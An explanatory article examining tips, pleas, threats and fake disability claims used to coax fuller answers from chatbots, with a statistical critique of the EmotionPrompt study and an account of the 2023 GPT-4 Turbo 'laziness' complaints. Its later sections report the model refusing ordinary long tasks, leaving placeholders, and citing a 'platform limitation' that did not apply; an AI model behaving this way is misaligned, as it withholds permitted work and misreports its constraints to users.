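# Tips, pleas and threats as prompt workarounds for lazy chatbot answers

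## How a chatbot's answer gets its length and how a prompt trick is tested

People add tips, pleas and threats to chatbot prompts in the hope of getting fuller answers. The practice spread after November 2023, when users of OpenAI's ChatGPT complained that it had started to leave out parts of the work they asked for. A *lazy answer* leaves out work in this way, for example by giving a template, a summary or a placeholder instead. A *workaround* is a sentence that a user adds to get a fuller answer without changing the task. A *tip offer* promises the model money, which is never paid. In a *disability claim*, the user claims to be unable to type or see, so that only a complete answer is useful. A *stakes claim* says that something important, such as the user's job, depends on the answer. Researchers also use the term *emotional prompts* for prompts with an added sentence meant to encourage,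 worry or move the model. EmotionPrompt is a specific method of this kind from 2023.

*Effort* here means how much of the requested work a model does, including any reasoning it produces before the answer. Like "lazy", the word comes from talk about people, but it is used here to describe behaviour, not feelings.

### Where an answer stops

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare each step to a very large logistic regression, the standard statistical method for turning weighted predictors into a probability. The model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, **h**. For every token *i* in its vocabulary it also has a list of learned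 weights, **w**ᵢ. The probability that token *i* comes next is

$$P(\text{next token} = i) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The vocabulary includes a marker for the end of the text, and the answer ends when the model generates it. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes this process mathematically. At every step the model chooses between the end marker and every other token, so even modest changes in the marker's odds can noticeably change the answer's length. If, to simplify, the marker had a 5% chance of appearing after each sentence, answers would average 20 sentences. At 10%, they would average 10. A workaround can affect an answer only through this same formula. Its extra words change **h**, which changes the odds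 of every token, including the end marker and the first characters of a placeholder comment.

Models learn from their training texts when to produce the end marker. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, cites earlier findings that some translation systems gave short outputs too high a probability and stopped too early, while models trained on long image captions kept writing after they had described everything in the picture. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a model that predicts, at every token, how much of an answer is left to write. Researchers can use its predictions to make answers shorter or longer, with some trade-off in quality.

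Answers also have hard length limits, separate from the model's learned habits. *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, lists codes for why an answer stopped. The code "end_turn" means the model ended the answer itself, and "max_tokens" means the answer reached a limit set by the developer. Another code covers answers that fill the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. An answer that breaks off in the middle of a line has probably hit a limit, and the fix is to raise the limit or ask the model to continue. A lazy answer usually ends normally, with the model's own end marker, but leaves the work unfinished.

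### What training and hidden instructions add

A model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this initial training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

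*Post-training* turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with example answers for the model to imitate. *Preference training* then rewards the answers that people like better. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts the answer that raters would prefer. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A further stage, which has grown quickly since 2024, uses tasks such as mathematics where software can check the result. Lambert points out that preference training scores a whole response, while imitation corrects one token at a time. Properties of the whole response, such as its length, can therefore raise or lower the reward.

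The length of an answer also depends on the *system prompt*, the developer's instructions that the model reads before the user's message. These instructions set general behaviour, such as a role or tone, and may include a request to be brief. People who use a chatbot through its website often cannot see them. The same question can therefore get a long answer in one product and a short one in another, even when both use the same model.

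### A complete answer and a lazy one

Programmers often ask a model to move a piece of code. Aider, a coding assistant built on language models, made a test out of such requests. One of them concerns a method called `_set_csrf_cookie`, which sits inside a larger class, a bundle of related code. The model has to turn it into a free-standing function with the same name and update every place that calls it. Hardly any invention is involved. A complete answer reproduces the whole body of the method in its new position, changes the calls and removes the original. A lazy answer may look like this:

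```python
def _set_csrf_cookie(request, response):
    # ...include original method body...
```

The user now has to do the copying they asked the chatbot to do. Other lazy answers would be a skeleton with blanks for the user to fill in, or a paragraph explaining how to move a method.

Later tests of workarounds measure three things that are easy to confuse. *Length* is how much the model wrote, *completeness* is whether it did all the requested work, and *correctness* is whether the work is right. Suppose a tip offer turns the two-line reply above into 400 words, with an introduction, a note on why free-standing functions are easier to test and some advice on checking the result, followed by the same placeholder. The answer is much longer but no more complete. If the model instead copies out the entire method but overlooks one call to the old version, the new function is complete but the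 answer is still wrong, because the program crashes.

Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes how its test distinguishes a fully moved method from a placeholder. The test has 89 tasks from nine open-source projects. For each one, a script checks that the edited file is still valid Python, that the function exists in its new place with about as many syntax elements as the original method, and that the old class has shrunk by about the same amount. Comments do not count as syntax elements, so a placeholder fails. This makes the test a good measure of completeness, but an edit with an overlooked call would still pass, and Aider concedes that this is "not a rigorous test" of whether the change works.

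Word count is a poor measure even of completeness. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values. It gave five, in 299 words. When they added an instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible, the answer was shorter, at 269 words. The five-item answer scored 0.90 out of 1 on an automatic measure of whether it covered the expected concepts, so even a coverage score can miss three absent items. On a request for a 1,000-word essay, the same instruction seemed to work very well, with 326 words without it and 988 with it. But the study reports only one answer for each condition, and Ma and Liu also raised the randomness setting when they added the instruction, so the results can't show what the instruction itself did.

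### Comparing a workaround with a baseline

A fair test compares the prompt with a *baseline*, the same prompt without the added sentence. The model version, system prompt, settings and task all stay the same. If the tester also rewrites the request more clearly, or adds "write out all the code", that change may explain any difference in the answers, rather than the tip or the plea.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) give a good example of the procedure in *Prompting Science Report 1*, though they measured correctness, not laziness. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some prompts opened with "Please answer the following question" and others with "I order you to answer the following question". Two other prompts were plainer, and one of these told the model how to format its reply. They ran each prompt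 100 times on each question, for a total of 19,800 runs per prompt and model.

The choice of baseline strongly affected the result. Under the strictest scoring, which required 100 right answers out of 100, GPT-4o did 7.1 percentage points worse with "Please" than with the formatted prompt, but showed no detectable difference from the unformatted prompt. A reader who saw only the first comparison might conclude that politeness harms performance.

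The hundred repetitions account for *sampling variation*, the differences between answers to one identical prompt that come from the random choice of words. Testers can turn a setting called temperature down to zero, which makes the model take its most probable token each time, but answers can still vary. Meincke and colleagues used temperature zero throughout, and many questions still got a right answer on some attempts and a wrong one on others. A user who asks once without a tip and gets 310 words, then once with a tip and gets 390, has learned very little, because two answers without a tip might have differed by as much.

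A tester needs several tasks for a related reason. On one question in that study, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 points higher with one of the two openings, while on another it was 63 points higher with the other. Over all 198 questions, the differences largely cancelled out. Testing on either question alone would have given a strong but misleading result, even with a thousand repetitions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the chance in which answers a model gives from the chance in which questions a tester chooses. In its simplest example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. A score like this typically changes by about five with a fresh draw of 100 questions, so a gap of two could easily be chance. Comparing both conditions on the same questions helps, because hard questions then lower both scores alike, and so does averaging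 many answers to each question. For a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that if two models of middling accuracy answer each problem once and the analysis ignores that the problems are the same, their scores must differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With matched problems and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

"Unlikely" here usually refers to a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the added sentence did nothing. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the workaround has a 97% chance of working. It also does not show whether the gain is big enough to matter, since with enough runs an extra four words per answer can be highly significant.

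The tester should also choose the measure before looking at any results. In the multiple-choice study, the same GPT-4o answers to the formatted prompt were scored in two ways. GPT-4o was 21.7 points better than random guessing when a question counted as passed if most of the 100 attempts were right. If all 100 had to be right, the lead fell to 5.1 points and was no longer significant. A tester who chooses between word count, lines of code, finished items and a quality score after seeing the results will often find one on which the favourite trick wins. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what level of performance would be good enough, and to justify it by what they need the output for. Some researchers go further and preregister, which means recording their predictions and methods before running the experiment.

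### Why the best of many phrasings misleads

Suppose someone tests twenty workarounds against the baseline at the 0.05 level, and none of them has any effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only that result is published, a useless workaround will appear to have good statistical support.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much a prompt can seem to help only because it was the best of many tried. They compared 36 alternative prompts with an original one on a task of spotting toxic comments, using accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst. The best of the 36 gained 1.9 percentage points. That was less than the 2.7 points they calculated the best of 36 would gain on average if no prompt were really better than the original.

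Selective reporting can make a prompt look better than it is, even when nobody means to cheat. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares adjusting prompts until the wanted result appears to p-hacking, the practice of reworking an analysis until its p-value drops below the threshold, and warns that researchers can do it without noticing. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar uses. For most models, the published score was above the median score from a range of plausible prompts. The developers may have reported the prompt that worked best for them. Users can collectively do the same thing, since people post screenshots of striking results and forget the dull ones.

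The usual remedies are to require stronger evidence when there are many comparisons, and to test the winning phrase on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Fang and colleagues apply the second remedy by exploring prompts, selecting one and evaluating it in separate steps. A gain that passes both checks may still be limited to one model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved results for the hardest group on Google's Gemma 3 12B, then ran them unchanged on GPT-4o mini and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B. None of the gains carried over to either model, and two of the prompts made results significantly worse on at least one.

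## The 2023 study that reported gains from emotional sentences

In July 2023, four months before the complaints about lazy answers began, Li and colleagues published a study of EmotionPrompt, a method that adds one sentence, such as "This is very important to my career," to the end of an ordinary prompt. They reported relative improvements of 8.00% on one collection of tasks and 115% on another. The Decoder's *gaslighting your chatbot could improve its performance* soon repeated the larger figure as "up to 115 percent". Both figures depend on picking the best of eleven sentences after seeing how each one scored, and the average gains in the same study are much smaller.

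### The eleven sentences

The researchers labelled their sentences EP01 to EP11. Some of the wordings below are shortened.

| Label | Added text | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EP01 | "give me a confidence score between 0-1 for your answer" | asks for a number as well as the answer |
| EP02 | "This is very important to my career." | makes a stakes claim |
| EP03 | "You'd better be sure." | warns |
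| EP04 | "Are you sure?" | expresses doubt |
| EP05 | "Are you sure that's your final answer?", then a hint to look again | expresses doubt, suggests a second check |
| EP06 | a request for a confidence score and the main reasons, then "This task is vital to my career" | asks for a number and an explanation, makes a stakes claim |
| EP07 | the question from EP05, then "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence." | expresses doubt, then encourages |
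| EP08 | "Embrace challenges as opportunities for growth." | encourages |
| EP09 | "Stay focused and dedicated to your goals." | encourages |
| EP10 | "Take pride in your work and give it your best." | encourages |
| EP11 | "Remember that progress is made one step at a time." | encourages |

Li and colleagues drew on three areas of psychology. The warnings, the doubts and the appeal to the user's career are based on research into self-monitoring, the way people adjust their behaviour to the impression it will make on others. The encouraging sentences come from social cognitive theory, which holds that people do better when they believe in their own ability. The sentences that express doubt also draw on work on emotion regulation, including how people cope by looking at a worrying situation differently. The researchers noted that in human studies, emotion can change behaviour and attitudes,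 but adding an emotional stimulus does not simply make people reason better. They left the discrepancy with their own results for later work.

The list contains no tip offer and no disability claim. Two entries, EP01 and EP06, change the task by asking for extra output. EP06 also asks for reasons, which can change an answer even without the mention of a career. If EP06 beats the plain prompt, a tester can't tell whether the emotional part contributed.

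### What the models had to do

The study covered six models. The smallest was Google's Flan-T5-Large, with 780 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Vicuna and Llama 2 had 13 billion each, and BLOOM had 176 billion. The other two were OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4.

One collection of tasks, Instruction Induction, has 24 small exercises, such as giving the first letter of a word, making a noun plural, adding two numbers or naming the larger of two animals. Most had 100 test questions, but one on telling cause from effect had 25 and one on rewriting sentences formally had 15. The other collection has 21 harder tasks from a large benchmark called BIG-Bench, with 100 questions each. In one of them, the model has to work out whether a list of directions leads back to the starting point. In another, it has to pick the funniest misspelling of a film title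 or band name.

Nearly all of these tasks measure correctness. Many of the right answers are a single word or number, such as the sum of 22 and 10, so there is little work for a model to leave out. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether emotional sentences reduce the placeholders and skeletons that users later complained of.

The researchers added each emotional sentence to prompts written by people and to prompts generated by Automatic Prompt Engineer, a program that has a language model propose instructions and keeps those that score well. On Instruction Induction, they also tested every combination with and without a few worked examples in the prompt. That makes four comparisons for Instruction Induction and two for BIG-Bench, where they used no examples.

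### Where 8% and 115% come from

For every comparison, the main results table has a row for the plain prompt, a row called "avg" for the mean of the eleven sentences and a row called "max". *NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, uses the same layout and explains that "max" takes the highest score any sentence achieved on each task, then averages those scores. A model's "max" can therefore combine its score with EP02 on plurals, EP09 on rhymes and EP05 on sums, if those sentences happened to do best.

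The headline figures can be rebuilt from these "max" rows. On Instruction Induction, the gains over the plain prompt were 6.95% and 7.38% without worked examples and 9.23% and 8.44% with them. On BIG-Bench they were 17.3% for the human prompts and 212.6% for the machine-written ones. Averaging the percentages gives

$$\frac{6.95+7.38+9.23+8.44}{4}=8.00 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{17.3+212.6}{2}\approx 115.$$

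So 115% was never an upper limit, as "up to" suggests. It is the midpoint between a modest gain and an enormous one.

The 115% improvement on BIG-Bench is less useful than it looks. Scores here run on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 means the level of human experts. The machine-written prompts started at 2.39, barely above chance, and reached 7.47 with the best added sentence for each task. That roughly tripled the score but added only about five points, and the plain human prompts already scored 10.16 with nothing added. A user with one of the machine-written prompts would have gained more by switching to the human one. Averaging each set of BIG-Bench scores before comparing them also reduces the improvement from 115% to about 55%.

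The "avg" rows give the expected score for a user who picks one of the eleven sentences at random. With the human prompts and no worked examples, the mean over all six models rose from 51.65 to 51.98 on Instruction Induction and from 10.16 to 10.61 on BIG-Bench. For GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, the average sentence lowered the Instruction Induction score from 80.75 to 78.96. Using the best sentence for each task raised GPT-4's score by only 0.85 points, while Vicuna had the largest gain, at 9.58 points. A later retest, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), also found that fixed emotional prefixes typically change average accuracy only slightly.

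### How the best of eleven gains without any effect

Picking a winner after scoring produces a gain even when all eleven sentences are useless. Take a task with 100 questions that a model gets right half the time, whatever sentence follows the prompt. Its score will usually not be exactly 50. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from the expected score, is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05,$$

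or 5 percentage points. A tester who now runs eleven useless sentences gets eleven scores scattered around 50. If their errors are independent, the highest of eleven will on average lie about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. That is 8 points, so the best sentence will typically score around 58. Against a plain prompt at 50, this looks like a relative improvement of 16%.

On the task with 25 questions, the standard deviation at the same success rate is 10 points, and the false gain would be about 16 points. Averaging over 24 tasks does not remove the problem, because the tester has picked a lucky score on each task and the errors all point upwards.

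The real effect must be smaller than this, because the eleven sentences share their test questions, and only the luck that differs from one sentence to the next can produce a false winner. With ρ as the correlation between scores under different sentences, the expected false gain is roughly

$$1.6\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 5 points, the false gain from selection is about 3.5 points. In EmotionPrompt's test of human prompts without examples, the score in the "max" row is 55.24, 3.6 points above the score for the plain prompts. The correlation of 0.8 is an illustrative assumption, and the noise differs between tasks and models, so the close match is partly luck. But selection alone could plausibly produce a gain of the reported size. The false gain would have been much smaller if the researchers had picked one sentence per model for all the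 tasks, and close to zero if they had picked each winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half.

Li and colleagues' temperature results also fit this account. They repeated eight of the tasks at five temperature settings, found that the gain from EmotionPrompt grew as the temperature rose, and concluded that the method works better at high temperatures. But more randomness also means more scatter among the eleven scores, and a higher maximum. EmotionPrompt's scores also fell less steeply than the plain prompt's as the temperature rose, and they suggested that it might make models more robust. The best of eleven attempts would hold up better than a single attempt even if the emotional sentences had no effect.

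### Ten negative sentences, and some effects too large for chance

Wang and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment with ten discouraging sentences, built around phrases such as "beyond your skill" and words such as "jealousy" and "regret". They used the same 45 tasks and five of the six models, leaving out BLOOM. Their headline gains were 12.89% on Instruction Induction and 46.25% on BIG-Bench, which also match the "max" rows exactly. The table shows the scores for human-written prompts without worked examples.

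| Added sentences and tasks | Plain prompt | Average sentence | Best sentence per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven from 2023, Instruction Induction | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Eleven from 2023, BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Ten negative ones from 2024, Instruction Induction | 56.08 | 54.37 | 62.03 |
| Ten negative ones from 2024, BIG-Bench | 14.31 | 14.96 | 18.37 |

If encouraging and discouraging sentences both appear to improve results by about the same amount, and only when someone picks the best-performing sentence afterwards, the emotional content probably isn't the cause. Neither study included a comparison with dull filler sentences of the same length, which would have helped settle this. The only neutral addition in the 2023 study was "Let's think step by step", a well-known instruction to show reasoning.

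The runs with worked examples give better evidence of an effect. In those runs, the average negative sentence raised Instruction Induction scores from 59.47 to 64.15 with human prompts and from 57.74 to 61.92 with machine-written ones. These gains don't depend on choosing the best sentence, but they still need some caution because the plain scores differed a lot between the two studies. On the same Instruction Induction tasks, Llama 2 scored 33.46 with the plain human prompts in the 2023 study and 54.85 in the 2024 one. A different version of the model or different settings may explain this 21-point difference, which is larger than the gain any model got from the best emotional sentences in this comparison.

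Some individual effects are also much too large to be explained by sampling variation. An early version of the EmotionPrompt study, with four models and eight tasks, reports scores for each sentence separately. Vicuna's accuracy at adding two numbers rose from 41% to 90% with the best sentence. BLOOM also started at 41% on this task. EP06, a request for a confidence score and reasons, raised Vicuna to 81% but lowered BLOOM to 14%. EP01, the other request for a confidence score, lowered BLOOM to 18%, while the plain appeal to the user's career raised it to 45%.

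These models were sensitive to what came after the question. BLOOM's results suggest that a request for a second number interfered with the sum, an effect unrelated to feelings. A weak model that gets 22 plus 10 wrong more than half the time may often be failing at the form of the answer, and almost any extra text could improve or worsen that form. GPT-4 had less to gain because it already handled most of the simple tasks.

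To try to explain the reported gains, Li and colleagues estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to Flan-T5-Large's output. Positive words such as "sure" and "success" made up more than half of the total on four of the eight tasks. This indicates that the added words influenced the model's answers, but it doesn't show that they improved them, since a word can contribute just as much to a wrong answer.

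### True answers with no information

The early version also reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on topics such as health, law and finance, many of which have a popular but false answer. One automatic judge scored whether each reply was true, and another scored whether it was informative. Wang and colleagues point out that the second score is needed because "I don't know" counts as true. Of the study's automatic measures, the informativeness score comes closest to measuring lazy answers.

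With the plain questions, 77% of Vicuna's answers were true and 32% were informative. Averaged over the eleven sentences, truthfulness rose to 82%, while the informative share fell to 5%. After "This is very important to my career", 97% of the answers were true and, to the nearest percent, none were informative. EP05, which hints at taking another look, produced 100% and 0%. "Let's think step by step" had the same effect, with 99% and 0%, so the emotional tone can't be the whole cause. But a stakes claim did make this model's answers less informative, the opposite of what users later wanted from it.

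ChatGPT's results were much more favourable. The average sentence raised its share of true answers from 75% to 80% and its share of informative ones from 53% to 68%. With 817 questions, sampling error on each share is under two points, and ten of the eleven sentences improved each measure. The increase was not due to EP01, which requests a confidence score, because the other ten sentences averaged 82% true and 65% informative. "Let's think step by step" barely changed truthfulness and lowered the informative share to 44%. These results are probably the study's best evidence that emotional sentences could get more substantive answers from a chatbot, though they cover only one model and one set of questions, and the answers were judged automatically.

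Li and colleagues reported that EmotionPrompt raised ChatGPT's truthfulness from 0.75 to 0.87 and its informativeness from 0.53 to 0.94, but those scores came from different sentences. EP04 and EP05 produced the 0.87, with informativeness of 0.67 and 0.62. EP01 produced the 0.94, but truthfulness fell to 0.61, the lowest of the eleven sentences. For Flan-T5-Large, the sentence with the highest truthfulness, 0.77, cut informativeness from 0.42 to 0.18.

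### What human raters preferred

Automatic scores suit short answers, so Li and colleagues also asked 106 people to rate GPT-4's longer replies to 30 questions, written with and without an emotional sentence in the prompt. Ten questions came from TruthfulQA, and fifteen came from a collection on social values, with subjects such as garbage sorting, depression and hiring. Of the other five, three asked for a poem and two for a summary. Replies to the emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher on average across ratings for performance, truthfulness and responsibility.

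This comes closer to what people use chatbots for, but the published examples make the cause hard to identify. Asked whether people with AIDS deserve sympathy, GPT-4 wrote 75 words after the plain prompt and more than three times as many after the emotional one. The longer answer included the remark "Confidence score is 1" and five numbered reasons, as EP06 instructs. A user who wrote "give your reasons" might have got the same answer, and the confidence score also made the two versions easy to tell apart.

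The longer answers were not always more complete. One of the examples chosen to show the method's advantages asks whether it is reasonable to call Western culture individual-oriented and Chinese culture family-oriented. The plain answer describes both cultures. The emotional version spends two sentences on Western independence and self-reliance, continues with "On the other hand", and then repeats those sentences almost word for word without discussing Chinese family values. In another example, a poem about the moon, the emotional version includes the line "In your light, I seek my career" and uses the word "career" twice more, seemingly because of the stakes claim in the prompt.

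The researchers describe two failures. When someone asked what happens after eating watermelon seeds, the answer to the plain prompt called it "generally safe", while the answer to the emotional prompt called it "completely safe" and ruled out any harm. The second answer is overconfident, and a prompt that demands certainty could plausibly produce certain-sounding wording without adding any knowledge. The other failure was on a question about how people view homosexuality. The plain prompt's answer was fuller and mentioned that some countries still impose legal penalties. The emotional prompt's answer left this out and ended with a confidence score of 0.9.

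In a smaller study in the early version, four volunteers rated ChatGPT's answers to 40 TruthfulQA questions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, with separate scores for three of the sentences. For depth, the plain prompt scored 2.73, "Are you sure?" 2.87, the encouraging EP11 3.10 and EP06 3.66. For supporting evidence, the plain prompt scored 2.84 and EP06 3.80, with the other two at 2.91 and 3.03. Clarity and relevance hardly changed. EP06, which explicitly asks for an explanation, did far better than the others. EP11 asks for nothing in particular but still gained more than a third of a point in depth, which is weak evidence for encouragement because the study used only four raters and one version of ChatGPT. Li and colleagues warned in the same version that changes to ChatGPT might prevent others from reproducing their results.

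### "Take a deep breath"

Two months later, an automatic search produced a similar-sounding sentence, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used one language model to search for instructions that would help another solve GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. In each round, the first model received the best 20 instructions so far with their scores, along with three sample problems, and wrote eight new instructions. The researchers scored these on about 260 training problems before the next round. The "deep breath" sentence appeared in round 107, after more than 800 attempts.

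Yang and colleagues then tested the winning sentence on all 1,319 test problems. Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of them with this sentence, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with nothing added. This result is much more reliable than a "max" row because the search didn't use these problems. There is still some selection, since the paper lists the instruction with the highest test score for each pair of models, but that can't explain a lead of more than eight points on 1,319 problems.

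The mention of a deep breath probably wasn't what raised the score. A different search found "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%, and "Let's do the math!" scored 76.3%. Friendly wording didn't reliably help either. "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, while the similar but longer "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored only 49.4%. Yang and colleagues took this as evidence of how sensitive the model was to small changes in wording.

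The PaLM 2-L in this test was also a pure text predictor with no post-training. The researchers placed the sentence at the start of its answer, as the opening words of a solution for the model to continue. They ran another search for text-bison, a related model trained to follow instructions. Text-bison solved 56.8% of the problems with nothing added and 68.5% with the best instruction they found, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:". Its gain was about 12 points, compared with 46 for PaLM 2-L. People who pasted the deep-breath sentence into ChatGPT were using it on a different kind of model and in a different position.

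## The tricks users shared in late 2023 and their first tests

The EmotionPrompt study mostly used tasks with short answers that were either right or wrong. The complaints of November 2023 were about long, tedious jobs that GPT-4 could apparently do but left much of to the user. People began to share sentences they thought would help if added to a prompt. By mid-December, two users had published small experiments, one on tips and one on the date.

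### What users saw in November

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of its strongest model, on 6 November. Three weeks later, X users were sharing many examples of unfinished work. Digital Trends' *Here’s why people are saying GPT-4 is getting ‘lazy’* (2023) quotes a 28 November post by Rohit Krishnan: "Convert this file? Too long. Write a table? Here's the first three lines." IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot* reports that a Reddit user asked for a data file with 15 entries of 8 columns each, and ChatGPT replied that this was too much to process.

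The Daily Dot's *Dawg it won't listen* recounts how Matt Wensing, a startup founder, asked ChatGPT to list every week up to 5 May 2024. ChatGPT replied that there were 24 weeks, that it could not write them all out, and that he could use a date calculator. The count was also wrong, because the period from 27 November contains exactly 23 weeks. Without offering a tip or pleading, Wensing then gave an example of the format he wanted, and ChatGPT wrote the list.

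Many of the complaints came from programmers. Eric Hartford asked for a small program in Kotlin and got a list of steps for writing it himself. When he asked explicitly for code, parts of it were missing. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked for the game Pong and found placeholders in the code even after telling ChatGPT not to use them. He would have preferred an answer cut off by the length limit, because he could then have pressed "continue" to get the rest.

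In *GPT-4 Turbo refusing to follow instructions*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one programmer described asking the model to refactor a 1,920-token file of code, that is, to reorganise it without changing what it does. The model answered that "the limitations of this platform" prevented it from returning the full code. Its answers could run to 4,096 tokens, enough for a result twice as long as the original. Another user guessed that OpenAI had trained the model to abbreviate because of this limit. That would explain why the model mentioned a limit that didn't apply, but nobody in the thread had evidence for it.

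Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, came closest to comparing GPT-4's behaviour over time. On 28 November he repeated a series of data analyses he had run in July. He found that GPT-4 still understood the analyses but "keeps telling me to do the work", though he called his testing anecdotal.

Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, described this as a difference between capability and behaviour. The model could still do the work, but no longer did it in response to the old prompts. The newsletter AI Snake Oil had made the same distinction that summer, when people were arguing over whether GPT-4 was getting worse. It explained that a model's abilities come from the first stage of training, while post-training strongly affects whether it uses them for a given prompt. If the problem is behaviour, different wording might plausibly fix it, which is the assumption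 behind the workarounds.

### What OpenAI said in December

The first explanations from inside OpenAI were informal. Will DePue, a researcher, asked users on 27 November to send him examples. Matsakis reported on 1 December that two employees had publicly blamed a known software bug for at least some of the problems. Owen Campbell-Moore, a product manager who mentioned a bug, added that he too was tired of ChatGPT asking him to write his own code.

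A week later, on 8 December, OpenAI (2023) wrote from ChatGPT's account on X that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" and was looking into a fix. It did not mention a bug, and added, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". Several people replied that an unchanged model could hardly have become lazier. OpenAI answered in a second post, which Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduces, that it did not mean the model had changed by itself. It said that differences in behaviour could be subtle, that perhaps only "a subset of prompts" had got worse, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice.

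On this account, the version of 11 November was lazier from the start for certain requests, and users took about two weeks to compare notes. OpenAI also said it checks new models with automatic evaluations and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. These tests could easily miss the problem. If most people ask short questions and like the new answers, the average improves, even if the few who want 300 lines of code are worse off. The company told users that training a chat model was "not a clean industrial process", the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Two training runs on the same data could produce models with noticeably different writing styles and habits of refusing requests.

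The statement about updates covered the model but not ChatGPT's system prompt. Mollick suspected that a change to that prompt might be involved, and pointed out that the mobile app already used a different prompt, which produced shorter answers. But a new system prompt can't be the whole cause, because the programmer with the 1,920-token file was using the API, the direct connection that OpenAI sells to developers, where they write the system prompt themselves.

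Another theory, with less support, was that OpenAI had shortened answers to save money. In mid-November it had been so short of computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers. Matsakis noted that shorter answers cost less to produce but found no evidence that the company had planned the saving. The change also may not have been new. Users had complained about a declining GPT-4 in June and July, and an OpenAI vice president had suggested then that heavy users simply notice more faults over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* mentions that GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer problems than its predecessor on recent coding benchmarks, and often only on a second attempt. Those results don't depend on users' impressions, but they measure correctness, and nobody had published a count of lazy answers before and after 11 November. OpenAI later changed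 the model, and in February 2024 Fortune (2024) reported chief executive Sam Altman's announcement that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy".

### The workarounds people passed around

Users began claiming to have a disability soon after the complaints started. In late November, one user wrote on X that begging ChatGPT for the full code had not worked, and another advised: "tell it you have no hands. this helps sometimes". Someone replying to OpenAI's statement of 8 December claimed to have fixed the problem with: "I don't have fingers, write the entire thing i'm asking for". By 11 December the practice was common enough for Android Authority's *We've come full circle with AI* (2023) to describe users "guilt-tripping the AI by mentioning a fake disability". A day later, Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* stated that ChatGPT "definitely works better" for users who say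 they have no hands, but cited no test. AI Chat Online's *Disabled Code Monkey* even advertises a customised ChatGPT that writes complete code for people with "broken hands".

A user's claim that they can't type might work through guilt, but it might also work as useful background information that makes clear which answer would help. Someone who can't type has no use for a template with blanks, so they need the full text. Offering a $200 tip gives no such reason, because the user might be just as happy with a summary. A tip would have to work through some looser association between money and long or careful answers.

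The prompts users recommended also tended to include a plain instruction. One participant in the forum thread suggested "I am disabled and unable to write this code", followed by a request for the code in "full, unabridged, executable form". The version about fingers also includes "write the entire thing". If these prompts produced complete answers, the instruction may have been the reason, so a fair baseline would keep it and remove only the claim of disability.

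Plain instructions and honest reasons did not always work either. The programmer with the 1,920-token file had explained that the new code had to be complete because another program would insert it automatically. This reason was presumably true, and it justified asking for complete code as well as having no hands did. The model still sometimes declined, and sometimes shortened the code with an ellipsis and a note that the remaining methods would follow the same pattern.

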